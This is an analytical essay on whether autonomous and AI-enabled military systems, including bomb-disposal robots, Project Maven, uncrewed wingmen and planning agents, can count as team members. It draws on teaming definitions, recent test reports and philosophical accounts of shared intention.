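# Can a Machine Be a Member of a Military Team? Shared Goals, Commitment, Solidarity and Trust

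## The question and the military systems it concerns

Armed forces and engineers use the term "human-machine teaming" when people carry out a task together with autonomous or AI-enabled systems. Examples range from a fighter pilot directing an uncrewed aircraft to an analyst using software that picks out vehicles in drone footage. Soldiers already work with such machines, but it is unclear whether the two form a team or whether "team" is just an appealing word for using complicated equipment.

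In February 2024, Quentin Ladetto, head of technology foresight at the Swiss defence procurement office, armasuisse, questioned whether a group that includes a machine can still be called a team. He was writing in the preface to *What, Why and When?* (Rickli, Mantellassi and Ladetto, 2024), a study by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy for his office. A team, he wrote, is usually a group of people who share a goal, each driven by solidarity with the others and the wish to surpass oneself in the common work. He asked whether we can expect the same values from a machine, or whether it would be better to speak of "interaction" or "use", which treat the machine as an instrument outside the human dynamic, however capable it is.

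The question matters because a soldier who hears that she has a new teammate may reasonably expect warning, help and perhaps loyalty from it, and she may act on those expectations under fire. Ladetto expected some readers to find the question trivial, since one could simply decree that anything is a team. He also had a procurement official's reason for asking it, because the term was already influencing a growing number of research programmes and budgets, and he wanted to know what it meant.

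### Why armed forces began to speak of teams

Rickli and colleagues trace the vocabulary to three developments. The simplest is that armed forces want large numbers of cheap uncrewed machines alongside their expensive crewed ones, because no army can replace tanks or fighter jets nearly as fast as drones are being lost in war. Ukraine reportedly lost over 10,000 drones a month in 2023. Armed forces also want to send machines where soldiers would probably die.

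An autonomous system, in the basic sense, is a machine that, once activated, selects some of its own actions without a person directing each one. Autonomy is therefore a matter of degree, and it is not the same thing as AI. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report by a committee of the US National Academies, divides it into two questions: autonomy from whom, and autonomy to do what? A soldier who may act only when ordered has little autonomy for that action, even though he can think for himself. A spacecraft that shuts itself down when it detects a fault has a lot of autonomy for that purpose and perhaps none for any other. Armed forces want more autonomous systems because jamming can cut the link to a remote operator, a person can steer only a limited number of drones at once, and software sorts data faster than people do.

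The last development is a shortcoming of AI-enabled systems, which were still brittle when the Geneva study appeared. They failed in surprising ways, and an adversary could fool them. Commanders have little reason to field a weapon whose behaviour they cannot predict, and there is strong political and ethical pressure to keep people involved in decisions to kill. So people still either approve the machine's actions or supervise them and can step in.

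People began to describe humans and military machines as teams because some of these machines do too much by themselves to be merely operated, but too little to be left alone. A machine with no autonomy is a tool and needs only an operator, while one that armed forces could safely leave alone would need no human partner. Heather Penney, a former F-16 pilot at the Mitchell Institute, a US air-power think tank, argued that the combat value of drone wingmen would depend mainly on how well they team with humans, more than on the weapons and sensors they carry, as Losey (2022) reported in *Air Force must build trust to add drone wingmen, report says*.

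### What a team is, on the standard definition

The usual starting point is a definition that the psychologist Eduardo Salas and colleagues published in 1992, in a chapter on team performance and training. Its parts are these:

- A team has two or more members, and the definition says "people".
- They interact "dynamically, interdependently, and adaptively". What each one does shifts with what the others do, none can finish the job alone, and they change their way of working when conditions change.
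- They work "toward a common and valued goal". Having the same goal is not quite enough, since the goal must also matter to them.
- Each has specific roles or functions.
- Membership has a limited life-span: people join for a task or a tour, and leave.

This definition is stricter than it looks. The National Academies committee applied it to an infantry soldier, who may depend heavily on his gun, helmet and map. None of these is a teammate, because none has capabilities that interlock with his or shares an understanding of the situation with him. The committee also excluded some all-human groups, such as several soldiers who each report separately to an officer and get separate orders back.

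It seems an engineer could build a machine that meets the requirements for roles and interdependence, but "people" and "valued" are harder to satisfy. Salas's definition does not mention solidarity or trust. Ladetto took solidarity from the ordinary meaning of "team", and soldiers would probably say he was right to. A machine could therefore satisfy most of Salas's list and still fall short of what Ladetto had in mind.

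### Four systems

Whether any of this fits a machine depends heavily on the machine. Four cases cover most of the range.

#### The bomb-disposal robot

A technician behind cover uses a controller and a screen to drive a bomb-disposal robot up to a suspicious package. She inspects the package through the robot's cameras, moves its arm, and decides whether to lift the package, cut it open or disrupt it where it lies. The robot carries out her commands and sends back pictures. It scores close to zero on the committee's two questions because it does nothing until she moves the controls.

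Armies have used bomb-disposal robots since the 1970s, when British soldiers sent the remote-controlled Wheelbarrow towards car bombs in Northern Ireland, and the robots are now ordinary equipment. They have almost no autonomy, but they belong on the list because they go up to bombs so that people don't have to.

#### Project Maven

The US Department of Defense began Project Maven in 2017 to process more surveillance footage than its analysts could watch. The software detects objects of interest, sorts them into categories and flags them. Analysts decide which flags to examine more closely and whether the software is correct, and other people decide what, if anything, to do about the object. *Battlefield Applications for Human-Machine Teaming* (Nurkin and Siegel, 2023) reports that by 2023 Maven was in use in the Pentagon and at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, the US agency for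 imagery and mapping.

Maven has some autonomy because it selects what to flag without being told where to look, but only within that one job. It does not take over a task from a tired analyst or hand one back. For that reason, Rickli and colleagues place it near the tool end of a continuum from tool to teammate.

#### The uncrewed wingman

An uncrewed wingman is a drone that flies with a crewed aircraft and carries out tasks assigned by that aircraft's pilot. It is also called a "loyal wingman" or, in the US Air Force, a "collaborative combat aircraft". In the version Nurkin and Siegel describe, one pilot assigns tasks to a handful of fairly cheap drones. They fly ahead of the crewed jet to scout, jam or strike, or to draw fire so that enemy air defences reveal their positions.

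In a December 2025 test at Australia's Woomera range, Boeing's uncrewed MQ-28 Ghost Bat did its own flying and positioning, while people kept the decision to shoot. It worked with two crewed aircraft, a Super Hornet fighter and an E-7A Wedgetail radar and command aircraft. The three took off from separate places and linked their sensors. According to OKDIARIO's *Boeing's MQ-28 Ghost Bat made its first appearance at Farnborough*, the Super Hornet found and tracked a target drone and passed the track to the others. The Ghost Bat adjusted its position and, after the Wedgetail relayed permission to fire, launched the missile that destroyed the target.

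American tests in 2026 followed the same order of events. On 15 July a prototype of Anduril's wingman, the YFQ-44A, fired a live missile at a simulated target over the Mojave Desert after a human operator had authorised the shot. The US Air Force says a person always holds this authority, according to *Air Force CCA Program Gets Names, Targets 500 Aircraft by 2032* (2026), on the investors' site Primary Ignition. In November General Atomics' rival aircraft, the YFQ-42A, became the first of the type to fire an air-to-air missile from an internal weapons bay, again at a simulated target, according to *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition* (Stassis, 2026).

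Both American aircraft are now in production. In June 2026 the Air Force awarded contracts for the airframes and for the "mission autonomy" software that runs the aircraft's part of a mission, as D'Urso (2026) reported in *U.S. Air Force Awards CCA Production Contracts*. The Air Force had been planning for just over 150 aircraft by the end of the decade, but in September its Secretary, Troy Meink, set a target of at least 500 by 2032. Báo Mới's *Không quân Mỹ đặt mục tiêu có ít nhất 500 UAV*, a Vietnamese report of his speech, gives the same figure. The software was moving more slowly than the airframes. On 28 September the general in charge of the programme said only that the service was getting close to its choice, according to Shephard Media's *US Air Force CCA programme to achieve multiple milestones*. This lag matters for the question of teamwork because the software is what would make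 the aircraft behave like a wingman. Both types were due to fly in a large exercise, Emerald Flag, in December, as Singsit (2026) reported in *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay*.

Australia plans a smaller fleet but has done more testing. *Australia prepares for next batch of 'Ghost Bat' warplane buddy drones* (Arthur, 2026) reports that its air force was on track in February 2026 to have ten operational Ghost Bats by 2028. The aircraft then joined Valiant Shield, a ten-day exercise in the western Pacific with forces from five countries. On 1 December, Australian Defence Magazine's *Boeing MQ-28 Ghost Bat successfully executes first air-to-ground strike* (2026) reported its first strike on a ground target. The Ghost Bat flew the mission and manoeuvred to its release point by itself, but it dropped the bomb only after a Boeing operator in a ground station approved the release,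 according to the Polish Portal Obronny's *MQ-28 Ghost Bat z nową, zabójczą zdolnością*.

Europe is further behind. In October 2026 Airbus and the American firm Kratos flew their U740 Valkyrie in Europe for the first time and gave it new tasks in mid-flight. Airbus still promises a combat-ready aircraft by 2029, though Berlin was reworking its competition at the time, according to Großwald's *Airbus and Kratos Fly the U740 Valkyrie in Europe* (2026). Boeing and Rheinmetall are also offering Germany the Ghost Bat, and the German firm Helsing is offering a new design, the CA-1 Europa. Volny's Czech-language *Německo vybírá bojový doprovod pro stíhačky* compares all three aircraft and reports that Airbus plans to pair the Valkyrie with the Eurofighter, a jet already in service. It is still undecided which new fighter might lead such drones later. The Franco-German FCAS project collapsed in 2026,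 and the German defence minister expects a decision on a successor by the end of March 2027, according to dpa's *Germany’s Pistorius Wants Fighter Jet Partnership Decision by March* (2026).

These were staged demonstrations in which the targets did not shoot back, and the accounts of them come largely from the manufacturers and the air forces that want the aircraft. The demonstrations are decent evidence of who does what when a plan works. But people usually find out whether they are in a team when a plan fails, and the demonstrations are much weaker evidence of how pilot and machine would behave towards each other then.

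#### The planning agent

The last case is an AI agent, a program with no physical body that works through multi-step tasks by itself. Such agents are now usually built on language models. In a headquarters, staff officers turn what the commander wants into a few possible plans, called courses of action, and test them against what the enemy might do. An agent on the staff would gather reports, draft and compare these plans, and point out where they clash. The officers would set the problem and check the agent's work, and the commander would choose a plan.

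In 2023 the US Marine Corps' School of Advanced Warfighting used war games to find out how language models could help people plan. Nurkin and Siegel report that the models supplied and connected layers of information, from the economics of a region to the dynamics of a single country. The planners used this to refine their courses of action and better understand the adversary. The models also tended to make things up, which is a serious fault in military planning. Models have improved a great deal since, so the trial gives some idea of how planners and models can divide the work, but is a weaker guide to what an agent can do in late 2026.

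Nurkin and Siegel want the Pentagon to count this kind of software as human-machine teaming, which is plausible under Salas's definition. An agent that drafts a plan, takes criticism and revises the plan works more like a member of a military staff than a bomb-disposal robot does, although the robot is the one exposed to explosions.

### Three ways to meet a criterion

Whether any of these machines shares a goal with its users, or shows solidarity with them, depends on what counts as doing so. People tend to mean one of three things, often without saying which. The labels used here for the three are for convenience and are not established terms in the field.

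One criterion for being a teammate is looking out for the others. A motion sensor on a path near a sleeping patrol sounds an alarm whenever somebody approaches, as a good sentry would. It meets the criterion in the functional sense, which requires only that the machine behave as a member who met the criterion would.

In the normative sense, the members of a team owe one another something, and can be blamed or wronged. A human sentry who took the sensor's place and wandered off for a smoke would let the rest of the patrol down. They could fairly resent it, and the army could punish him, because he owed them his attention. If the sensor's battery dies, the patrol may well curse the sensor, but whoever should have changed the battery has to answer for it.

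In the perceived sense, a machine meets a criterion if the human members feel or believe that it does. A patrol might, for example, give the sensor a nickname and sleep better because they feel it is watching over them. Researchers already study this perception separately. Wynne and Lyons, whose work the National Academies committee cites, coined the term "teammate-likeness" for how far an operator perceives a machine as a teammate and not merely as a tool.

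The three do not always occur together. A patrol may trust its sensor with their lives when the battery is flat, or distrust one that works perfectly. Much of the disagreement about machine teammates comes from people answering the question in different senses. The National Academies committee rejected the idea that every member of a military team must be human because it defined membership by what a member must do, know and contribute. Ladetto was asking whether one can expect the same values of a machine as of a comrade, which a list of functions cannot fully answer.

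## How strict a definition of "team" should be

Rickli and colleagues give a strict answer to Ladetto's question. They concluded in 2024 that no armed force yet had a true human-machine team, and that most so-called human-machine teams were soldiers working with advanced tools.

They argue first from the word's origin, saying that engineers and officers took "teaming" from sociology and often dropped its original meaning, a relationship among people. This is roughly right (the Salas definition they rely on comes from psychology), but it doesn't prove much. Words often change meaning when they move into a new discipline, and farmers were calling two plough horses a team long before anybody studied teams in offices. An engineer who uses the word differently from a sociologist does harm only if the difference misleads someone.

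Rickli and colleagues do think it misleads. If every interaction between a person and a machine counts as a team, they argue, the word is empty. An officer who hears that a new system will "team" with her soldiers can't tell whether it will answer them, take over a task from them or just show them a picture. This is hard to dispute. They conclude that the word should apply only to relationships with the social complexity of human teams, and they list what to look for:

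- Shared mental models. The members have matching ideas of the task and of each other, so each can predict what the others will do.
- Real autonomy, by which they mean some self-determination, including a part in deciding who does what.
- Coordination and communication in both directions.
- Fluid task allocation. Jobs move between members as conditions change.
- Shared situational awareness, a common grasp of what is going on around them.

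The risk of "team" becoming an empty word is a weak reason to require everything on this list. Requiring only interdependence and two-way communication would already exclude the rifle and the map, which is enough to stop the word from meaning everything. The other requirements need a separate argument. Rickli and colleagues argue that teams are social, and that a machine without the social side is a tool, however advanced. Someone who thinks a team is mainly a way of getting work done will not accept that.

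### The drone and the artillery

"Can a Machine Be a Member of a Military Team?" tests wording from the UK Ministry of Defence's *Human-Machine Teaming* (2018), a concept note meant to guide the design of future British forces. The ministry describes human-machine teams as "the effective integration of humans, artificial intelligence (AI) and robotics into warfighting systems", using the strengths of people and technology to outperform opponents.

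Rickli and colleagues contrast this with a familiar scene from Ukraine. A soldier flies a drone, and image-recognition software picks out a target in the video. The soldier passes the location to an artillery unit, which destroys the target. The scene has a human, a robot and AI working together effectively, so it fits the British wording. But it has none of the five features. The drone goes where the soldier steers it. The software marks objects on a screen but cannot discuss them. Nobody swaps tasks, and the software has no understanding of the gunners' goal.

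The test gives good grounds for rejecting that sentence, which would also cover a great deal of well-run equipment. It gives weaker grounds for rejecting the rest of the note. The ministry also wants operators to be able to vary how closely they control a machine, leave it alone on low-risk tasks, and pass control to whoever understands the situation best. This is a kind of fluid task allocation, although only people do the allocating. The ministry calls the machines a "flexible pool of assets" and "additional tools" for the team, which suggests that the team consists of the people. It also cites trials in which operators controlled swarms of 80 or more drones, provided that the swarm appeared to them as a single entity. That is a good way to reduce the demands on an operator's attention, but it would be odd to call each drone a teammate.

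The two sides also had different machines in mind. The ministry limited its note to narrow AI, which is built for specific tasks, and warned that its assumptions would fail if machines came to match all the abilities of the human brain. Rickli and colleagues think a true teammate would need highly capable general-purpose AI, which the ministry had mostly left out.

*Shifting definitions* (2018), by Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons, recalls that the ministry had earlier defined autonomous weapon systems strictly, partly by their ability to understand "higher level intent and direction". Few machines of the time could have met that standard, which made it easier for the ministry to say that it operated no lethal autonomous systems. "Team" carried no such legal or political risk, and a loose meaning let almost any programme qualify. The wording has also lasted. *Give us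 a hand, mate!*, a review of research for defence by Patel, Boardman and colleagues, describes future military advantage in nearly the same phrase.

### From tool to collaborator to teammate

Rickli and colleagues propose a continuum, so that systems that fall short of being teammates need not all be called mere tools. A remotely piloted surveillance drone sits at the tool end, and Project Maven is a little further along. The uncrewed wingman is past "collaborator" but short of "teammate". Their example is the Kratos Valkyrie, which an onboard AI system had flown alongside crewed aircraft in October 2023. They place only "future capabilities" at the far end.

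The middle position is useful because it gives armed forces an accurate word for most of what they are building. Researchers already make similar distinctions. *Defining human-AI teaming the human-centered way* (Berretta, Tausch and colleagues, 2023) describes a progression from co-existence through cooperation to collaboration, in which people and machines work more closely and depend on each other more at each stage. Teaming is the final stage, where the closest collaboration also includes social bonding. A joint publication by the British defence think tank RUSI and the American Special Competitive Studies Project (2024) also distinguishes "human-machine collaboration" from "human-machine teaming".

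On this scale, a pilot and a drone collaborate if they divide a job and adjust to each other as they work. To be a team, they would also need some sense of belonging together, which is much harder to build or test.

The continuum is flawed, though, because moving along it represents both a more complex relationship and more mature technology, and these don't always increase together. A staff officer can use a very advanced planning agent just by typing a question and copying out the answer. Her software belongs near the teammate end, but her relationship with it belongs near the tool end. It seems better to place the relationship on the continuum first and then ask what technology it needs.

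### What different researchers require

Rickli and colleagues adopt the definition that Berretta and colleagues drew up after reviewing the field, and they quote conditions from two other groups. O'Neill and colleagues, in *Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2022), reviewed experiments with autonomous partners. Brill and colleagues, in *Navigating the Advent of Human-Machine Teaming* (2018), wrote that teammates act benevolently, to help one another and to further the team's goals. Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass gave a more sceptical list in *Can robots be teammates?* (2007). They argued that robots lack humanlike mental models and a sense of self, so people may find them untrustworthy and reject them.

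The table sorts the conditions into functional and normative, in the senses set out earlier, and lists caring about the other team members as normative. Some conditions could be read as either.

| Source | Functional | Normative | Could be either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berretta and colleagues | Complementary abilities; interdependence; changing roles; two-way communication; shared intents, awareness and mental models | None stated | Common goal; trust |
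| O'Neill and colleagues | High agency; communication; conveying intent; shared mental models; interdependence | None stated | None |
| Brill and colleagues | Complementary functions; shared knowledge and awareness; learning | Benevolence | Freedom to act within social and other limits; mutual trust |
| Groom and Nass | Shared mental models; knowing and filling a role | Putting the group's needs before one's own | Common goal; trust; welcoming interdependence |

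Every item on O'Neill and colleagues' list is functional, so an engineer could in principle build a machine that meets them all but has no obligations to anyone. Berretta and colleagues complain that this approach lets technical capability overshadow the mutual support that makes a team. But their own definition mentions neither mutual support nor the social bonding that puts teaming at the top of their ladder, and "trust" is the only word in it that could cover them.

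A sufficiently capable machine could also meet the strict definition. Rickli and colleagues say a lot about sociology, but such a machine could have all five features on their list. Their definition requires a lot of ability but little loyalty or obligation, so a machine could meet it without showing any of the solidarity that Ladetto asked about.

Benevolence is the clearest exception, but it also has a functional version. An uncrewed wingman that warns the pilot it flies with of a missile behaves as a benevolent wingman would, whether or not it wishes her well. Brill and colleagues' wording covers both senses of benevolence, so two engineers could accept the condition and disagree about whether a given aircraft meets it.

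### The case for a looser definition

Rickli and colleagues interviewed S. Huber, an expert in human factors (the study of how people work with equipment), who doubted that anyone needs to define these teams in sociological terms. In Huber's view, machines are inherently different from people, so the requirements of human teams are the wrong standard for them. An engineer who tries to copy a human teammate may spend years giving a machine social skills that a pilot doesn't need it to have, while neglecting what machines do better than people.

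For example, Huber suggested replacing shared situational awareness with distributed awareness. A pilot and a drone don't need to have the same information. The drone can track forty radar signals while the pilot knows why the mission matters, as long as each gets what it needs from the other in time. Human crews also work this way, so distributed awareness is a better condition for people too.

People also seem to apply different standards to machines already. Walliser and colleagues paired participants with either a person or an autonomous system and told them to treat this partner as either a teammate or a tool. *Foundational concepts in person-machine teaming* (Greenberg and Marble, 2023) reports that participants in the teammate condition sent more messages about the task. They sent these to machines as often as to people, but sent acknowledgements and comments on performance only to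 people. They could evidently coordinate with a machine without all the courtesies of a human team, although Walliser and colleagues took the result as a reason to make machines more social.

Another reason to hesitate is how much a strict definition would throw out. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, collected 54 experiments on human-AI teams from papers up to April 2025. They sorted them with categories that psychologists use for human teams: how members depend on each other, whether their roles are interchangeable, who leads, and how information flows. Five main types came out:

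- In 18 studies an AI assistant made a recommendation and one person decided, for example when labelling photographs.
- In 11 studies three or more members had different jobs and worked closely together.
- In six studies one person and one AI went back and forth because neither could finish alone, with one of them in charge throughout.
- In four studies one person and one AI did the same job side by side, such as scoring goals in the video game *Rocket League*.
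- In three studies a larger group of people and AI shared the same job, such as agreeing on quiz answers.

Hughes and Habli calculate that 25 of the 54 studies (46%) drop out if a team needs an AI that is more than a tool and has unique abilities. This definition excludes the AI assistants because it is hard to say what makes them more than tools. That seems right, because in the typical study of an AI assistant the human could have done the whole task alone and always made the final decision.

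But requiring unique roles also excludes groups whose members all do the same job, which seems wrong. Two infantrymen with the same rifle and the same training are teammates if anybody is. The requirement comes from an engineer's reason for buying machines, that they can do what people can't, and has little to do with what makes a team.

The remaining studies include a good military example, in which an AI navigator plans the route and supplies waypoints, a human pilot flies the aircraft, and a human photographer takes reconnaissance pictures. Each leads a part of the work, and none can complete the mission without the others. This fits most of Salas's definition, even though the navigator shows no affection.

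Hughes and Habli ask whether a framework built for human teams may be too restrictive, but they don't defend calling everything a team. They note that a generous reader could find interdependence even in a calculator. They worry mainly that results won't transfer. An air force can learn little about software that proposes targets to an officer from a finding about shared leadership in a video game, even if both papers have "human-AI teaming" in the title. Their sorting relied partly on judgement, since one author did the coding and they had to adjust some categories for machines. But the types differ enough that this probably doesn't affect the main point.

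### How a word loses meaning on the way to a machine

Engineers usually turn a concept into a working definition that they can build and test. This works well for walking or grasping, but Greenberg and Marble argue that for social concepts such as "team" it acts like "lossy compression", which makes a photograph file smaller by discarding detail. The resulting definition is easier to handle but blurrier. They think vulnerability, a person's exposure to harm if her partner fails, is usually lost first.

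Their method, the "semantic mapping pipeline", tracks such changes across a large body of writing. The researchers first collect papers and policy statements that contain the term or closely related terms, and add more from the bibliographies. They then screen the papers for relevance and label each one with the term's meaning in it, using a list drawn up beforehand and adding any new meanings they find.

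Software then maps the vocabulary. It links terms that occur together, shows frequently cited terms larger, and uses colour to mark academic fields. Citation patterns show whether engineers and social scientists read each other or merely use the same word. Finally, the researchers look at grammar. Nearby nouns help show whether two papers discuss the same concept, adjectives show how writers describe it, and prepositions show to whom or what it applies. The researchers compare these uses with how people use the same terms about each other and in everyday speech.

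Greenberg and Marble describe only a preliminary run and discuss "teaming" in qualitative terms, so their claim that engineers often misuse the word rests on argument and examples. They don't report, for instance, that psychologists write about commitment to a team and trust between its members while engineers write about a team's performance, which would be evidence of lost meaning. The British wording is a fair example of what they mean. It keeps the people and the joint effort from Salas's definition, but loses the roles, the mutual adjustment and the goal that members value.

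They don't want to ban the word, since they think such bans rarely succeed. They want a definition that engineers can design to and measure reliably, and that keeps what matters about human teams. The five features of the strict view only partly meet this standard, because nobody can reliably measure "real autonomy". The British phrase is no better, because almost any working system would satisfy it.

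### What the Air Force measured in DASH 3

The US Air Force's 2025 experiments make a good test of both views because "teaming" is in their name, the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In the third round, in Las Vegas, six teams from industry and one from the Air Force worked with American, Canadian and British operators to try out software that generates courses of action, such as several ways for a bomber to reach a target, each with its own risks and needs for refuelling and other support.

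The Air Force itself reported the results on DVIDS, the US military's media service. Its programme lead, Colonel John Ohlund, said the software produced plans in under a minute and the best tools reached 97% "viability and tactical validity". People typically took around 19 minutes, and 48% of their options were viable and valid.

These figures are striking, but they come from the organisation that runs the programme, and they compare the best machines (97%) with people in general (48%). The Air Force also said that the machines were "up to 90% faster", although a drop from 19 minutes to under one is a saving of about 95%. In its account, the Air Force does not explain who judged the plans or how many there were. Operators also had to add weather effects by hand because the simulation did not fully include them.

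The figures compare machine output with human output, so they don't measure how well people and machines work together. To measure teamwork, the Air Force would have to compare people working with the software against people alone and against the software alone. It could then check whether operators caught the software's bad plans or threw out good ones, and whether operators and software adjusted to each other when the mission changed halfway through. If the software really is right 97% of the time and people 48%, a careless operator could easily make the joint result worse than the software's alone.

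The operators' comments are the closest thing to evidence of teamwork. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who was sceptical at first, called some of the outputs "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation, and described the AI as "a helpful tool". Captain Dennis Williams of the Royal Canadian Air Force spoke of "machine teammates".

DASH 3 was clearly human-machine teaming on the loose definition, because it combined people and AI effectively for a military purpose, but not on the strict one. The software proposed plans and people made the decisions, which makes it close to Hughes and Habli's AI assistant, although operators who built on a draft did more than accept or reject it. The strict definition is more informative here because it shows what is missing from the results and what a better experiment would test. The software may still be worth having, as the loose view holds. Commanders who need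 plans quickly may not care whether it is a teammate, and the Air Force could have called the experiment a test of planning tools without losing anything.

### Which capabilities exist in late 2026

Rickli and colleagues thought in 2024 that a true team needed technology that did not yet exist. They cited Seeber and colleagues, who had written in 2020 that machine teammates would have to do at least some of the work of defining problems, weighing solutions, making plans, acting on them, learning from past interactions and taking part in reviews afterwards. AI agents of late 2026 routinely do much of this. They plan and carry out long tasks with software, report what they did and revise it after criticism. Their learning is more limited. Many keep notes between sessions, but working with one crew for a year doesn't usually change the underlying model the way it changes a human colleague.

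Two-way communication exists at least in a headquarters with a good connection, where agents can ask questions and object to a plan in ordinary language. It is less certain at the front, where Rickli and colleagues expect jamming to interrupt the link and frightened soldiers to give unclear orders. In the wingman tests of 2025 and 2026, aircraft received tasks and permissions more than they discussed them.

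Fluid task allocation already partly exists. An agent can divide up a job and return the pieces it can't do. The difficult part is what engineers call a "graceful handoff", when a machine reaches its limits and a person takes over. The machine has to recognise the limit, and the person has to be paying enough attention to step in. A better model helps the machine recognise its limits, but a pilot who is trying to survive may still be too busy to take over.

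Shared awareness is also partial. The three aircraft at Woomera had the same data on the target's track, but we can't tell from this whether the Ghost Bat's software understood at all what the track meant to the crews.

Shared mental models are the least certain. In 2019 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, called AI's inability to represent and model its human partners the biggest single obstacle to teaming. That claim now needs qualifying, since language models can often infer what a user wants from a few lines. But in a team, the human's model of the machine and the machine's model of the human must both stay accurate through a long and confusing mission. The published results of the wingman tests and DASH 3 include no measure of that.

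Real autonomy is different, because armed forces deliberately withhold some of it, above all the decision to shoot. A human wingman also needs permission to fire under many rules of engagement, and nobody thinks this makes him less of a teammate, so a definition of "team" shouldn't require a machine to have self-determination. If it did, an air force that keeps people in charge of killing could never fully have a human-machine team, however good its software became. Brill and colleagues' condition, freedom to use one's judgement within limits that others set, fits both the wingman and the soldier better.

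## Whether a machine can share a goal

Many definitions of a team require a common goal. Salas wanted a "common and valued" one, and Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (*Human–Autonomy Teaming*, 2021) cite a definition from management research in which team members "share at least one common goal". But "share" can mean each having the same thing separately, as two strangers share a birthday, or having one thing together, as two soldiers share a tent. A pilot and a drone that are both set on destroying the same radar might share that goal in either sense.

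### Matching aims and joint aims

Suppose a farmer needs a bridge to stay open so that he can take his milk to market, and an army platoon needs the same bridge for its supply trucks. They want the same outcome, though neither has to know that the other exists. Once the farmer sees the soldiers guarding the bridge, and they see him drive over it every morning, each also knows what the other wants. Even so, the soldiers could leave one night without telling him, and he would have no cause for complaint.

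But if they agree to keep the bridge open together, with the farmer watching the river for floating mines while the soldiers sleep, they hold the aim jointly. If the soldiers then leave without a word, the farmer will sit up all night for nothing, and he will want to know why nobody told him.

Matching aims don't become a joint aim just because everybody knows about them. The computer scientists Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990) showed this in *On Acting Together* with the example of a two-car convoy. Driver A leads and driver B follows until B recognises the way home. Both intend this, and each knows that the other does. But if A realises he doesn't know where B lives, he has to give up leading, and nothing in the arrangement stops him from speeding off. If B recognises his street, he can pull over without signalling to A.

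The convoy can break up even if both drivers are considerate and neither has given up. A might make a turn that leads B to conclude, wrongly, that A can no longer lead him. B might stop with engine trouble, and A might assume that B now knows the way. Even if neither would make such a mistake, each may worry that the other will. Knowing what the other driver wants doesn't solve this. Each needs to be able to count on the other to signal when the job is over and to carry on until that signal comes.

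A pilot ordered to destroy a radar and a drone with the same radar in its mission file are like these two drivers. Their aims match, and each may even have accurate information about the other's orders. That still leaves open what either will do for the other when something changes.

### Searle's we-intentions

The American philosopher John Searle thought that an action is joint because of what is in each participant's mind. In his best-known example, from 1990, people scattered around a park run to a shelter because it has started to rain. In a second version, the same people make the same movements as members of a dance troupe performing there. An onlooker would see no difference, but only the dancers are doing something together. Searle explained this by saying that each dancer has a "we-intention", which she could express as "we are running to the shelter", and that her intention to run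 there herself derives from it.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency*, Searle held that we-intentions are a basic kind of intention that can't be built out of ordinary ones. He imagined a class of business-school graduates who have learned from Adam Smith that selfishness benefits everyone. Each sets out to do his part in helping humanity by getting rich, and believes that the others are doing the same. They know they have a common goal, but they hardly seem to be acting together.

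A person can have a we-intention that nobody else shares. Searle accepted that a man might think "we are pushing the car" when the other person is only stretching his calves before a run, or when the man is hallucinating and there is no other person. A pilot could therefore have a we-intention about herself and a drone, even if the drone has none. She would sincerely think "we are attacking the radar" but be mistaken about the "we". She and the drone would share a goal only in the perceived sense.

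We can't tell from behaviour whether the drone could have a we-intention too, since the dancers and the picnickers move identically. Searle would almost certainly have said it couldn't, because he argued in 1980 that running a program is never enough to give a machine understanding or intentions. That argument is still disputed, but Searle says so little about what we-intentions do that someone who rejects it gets little help from him in deciding what a machine would need to have one.

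He also leaves out how the we-intentions of different people must fit together. If one friend intends that "we" spend the afternoon at the beach and the other that "we" spend it in the library, both have we-intentions but no shared plan. This is a serious gap for a pilot, who needs the drone's plans to fit hers whatever is going on inside it.

### Bratman's meshing plans

The philosopher Michael Bratman starts from the plans. Bratman, in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, treats ordinary intentions as parts of a planning system. Someone who plans to visit her sister in Boston next month has to work out how to get there. She has to rule out a ticket to Paris for the same days, and she shouldn't reconsider the trip every morning for no reason. Bratman thinks that people who can plan in this way already have most of what they need to act together. His example is two people who travel to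 Boston, and he sets out five conditions:

1. Each intends that they travel together. It is not enough for each to intend his own journey.
2. Each intends that this happen partly through the other's intention. Throwing the other person into the boot of the car doesn't count.
3. Each intends that their detailed plans mesh, meaning that both can be carried out, and each responds to what the other does.
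4. Each will keep the intention if the other keeps it, and otherwise drop it, other things being equal.
5. All of this is out in the open, so that each has evidence of it.

Readiness to help follows from the first condition. If a traveller intends that he and his companion both get to Boston, and sees that she can't manage her luggage, he has a reason to carry it, because otherwise they won't both get there. He doesn't have to be fond of her, and they may even be travelling for different reasons.

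The bomb-disposal robot fails the second condition. A technician uses its arm much as she would use her own, so the robot does not act on any plan of its own. The legal philosopher Shapiro (2011), in *Massively Shared Agency*, describes a similar failure in which one cook takes hold of the other's hands and chops the vegetables with them. An uncrewed wingman that flies itself could do better. Its software could have the goal that the pair complete the attack, change its route when the pilot changes hers, and move to draw fire away from her when she is in trouble.

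The fourth condition fits drone wingmen poorly, whether or not they have minds. Air forces want them cheap enough to lose some, and a sensible pilot will plan to carry on if one of her drones breaks off. Each drone's plan depends on the pilot's far more than hers depends on any single drone's. The dependence is more equal between the pilot and her drones as a group.

#### Does a stored plan count as an intention?

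A sceptic will say that the wingman's software only stores a plan and doesn't intend anything. The usual reply is that an intention is whatever plays the planning role. Shapiro describes Bratman's approach as broadly functionalist, meaning it identifies a mental state by what the state does. A shared intention coordinates people's actions and planning, and limits what they bargain about when they disagree. Bratman adds that different psychological mechanisms could play these roles.

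On this view, a stored plan is an intention if it sets the next problem to solve, excludes options that conflict with it, and stays in place until there is a reason to change it. Good planning software does all of this, but bargaining is harder. A planning agent in a headquarters can argue with a staff officer over which of two routes to take, but a wingman that only receives tasks cannot bargain with its pilot.

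In Shapiro's account of Bratman, however, a shared intention is a state that plays these roles and also *ought* to play them. A traveller who knowingly fails to board the plane can be criticised as irrational. If a wingman's planner drops a step that the attack depends on, engineers will call it a fault and look for the error in the code. A machine whose states play these roles therefore shares a goal in the functional sense, but whether it does so in the normative sense remains undecided. Bratman doesn't think that every shared intention creates obligations between the participants, so the normative sense may matter less on his account than on Margaret Gilbert's, which bases acting together on joint commitment.

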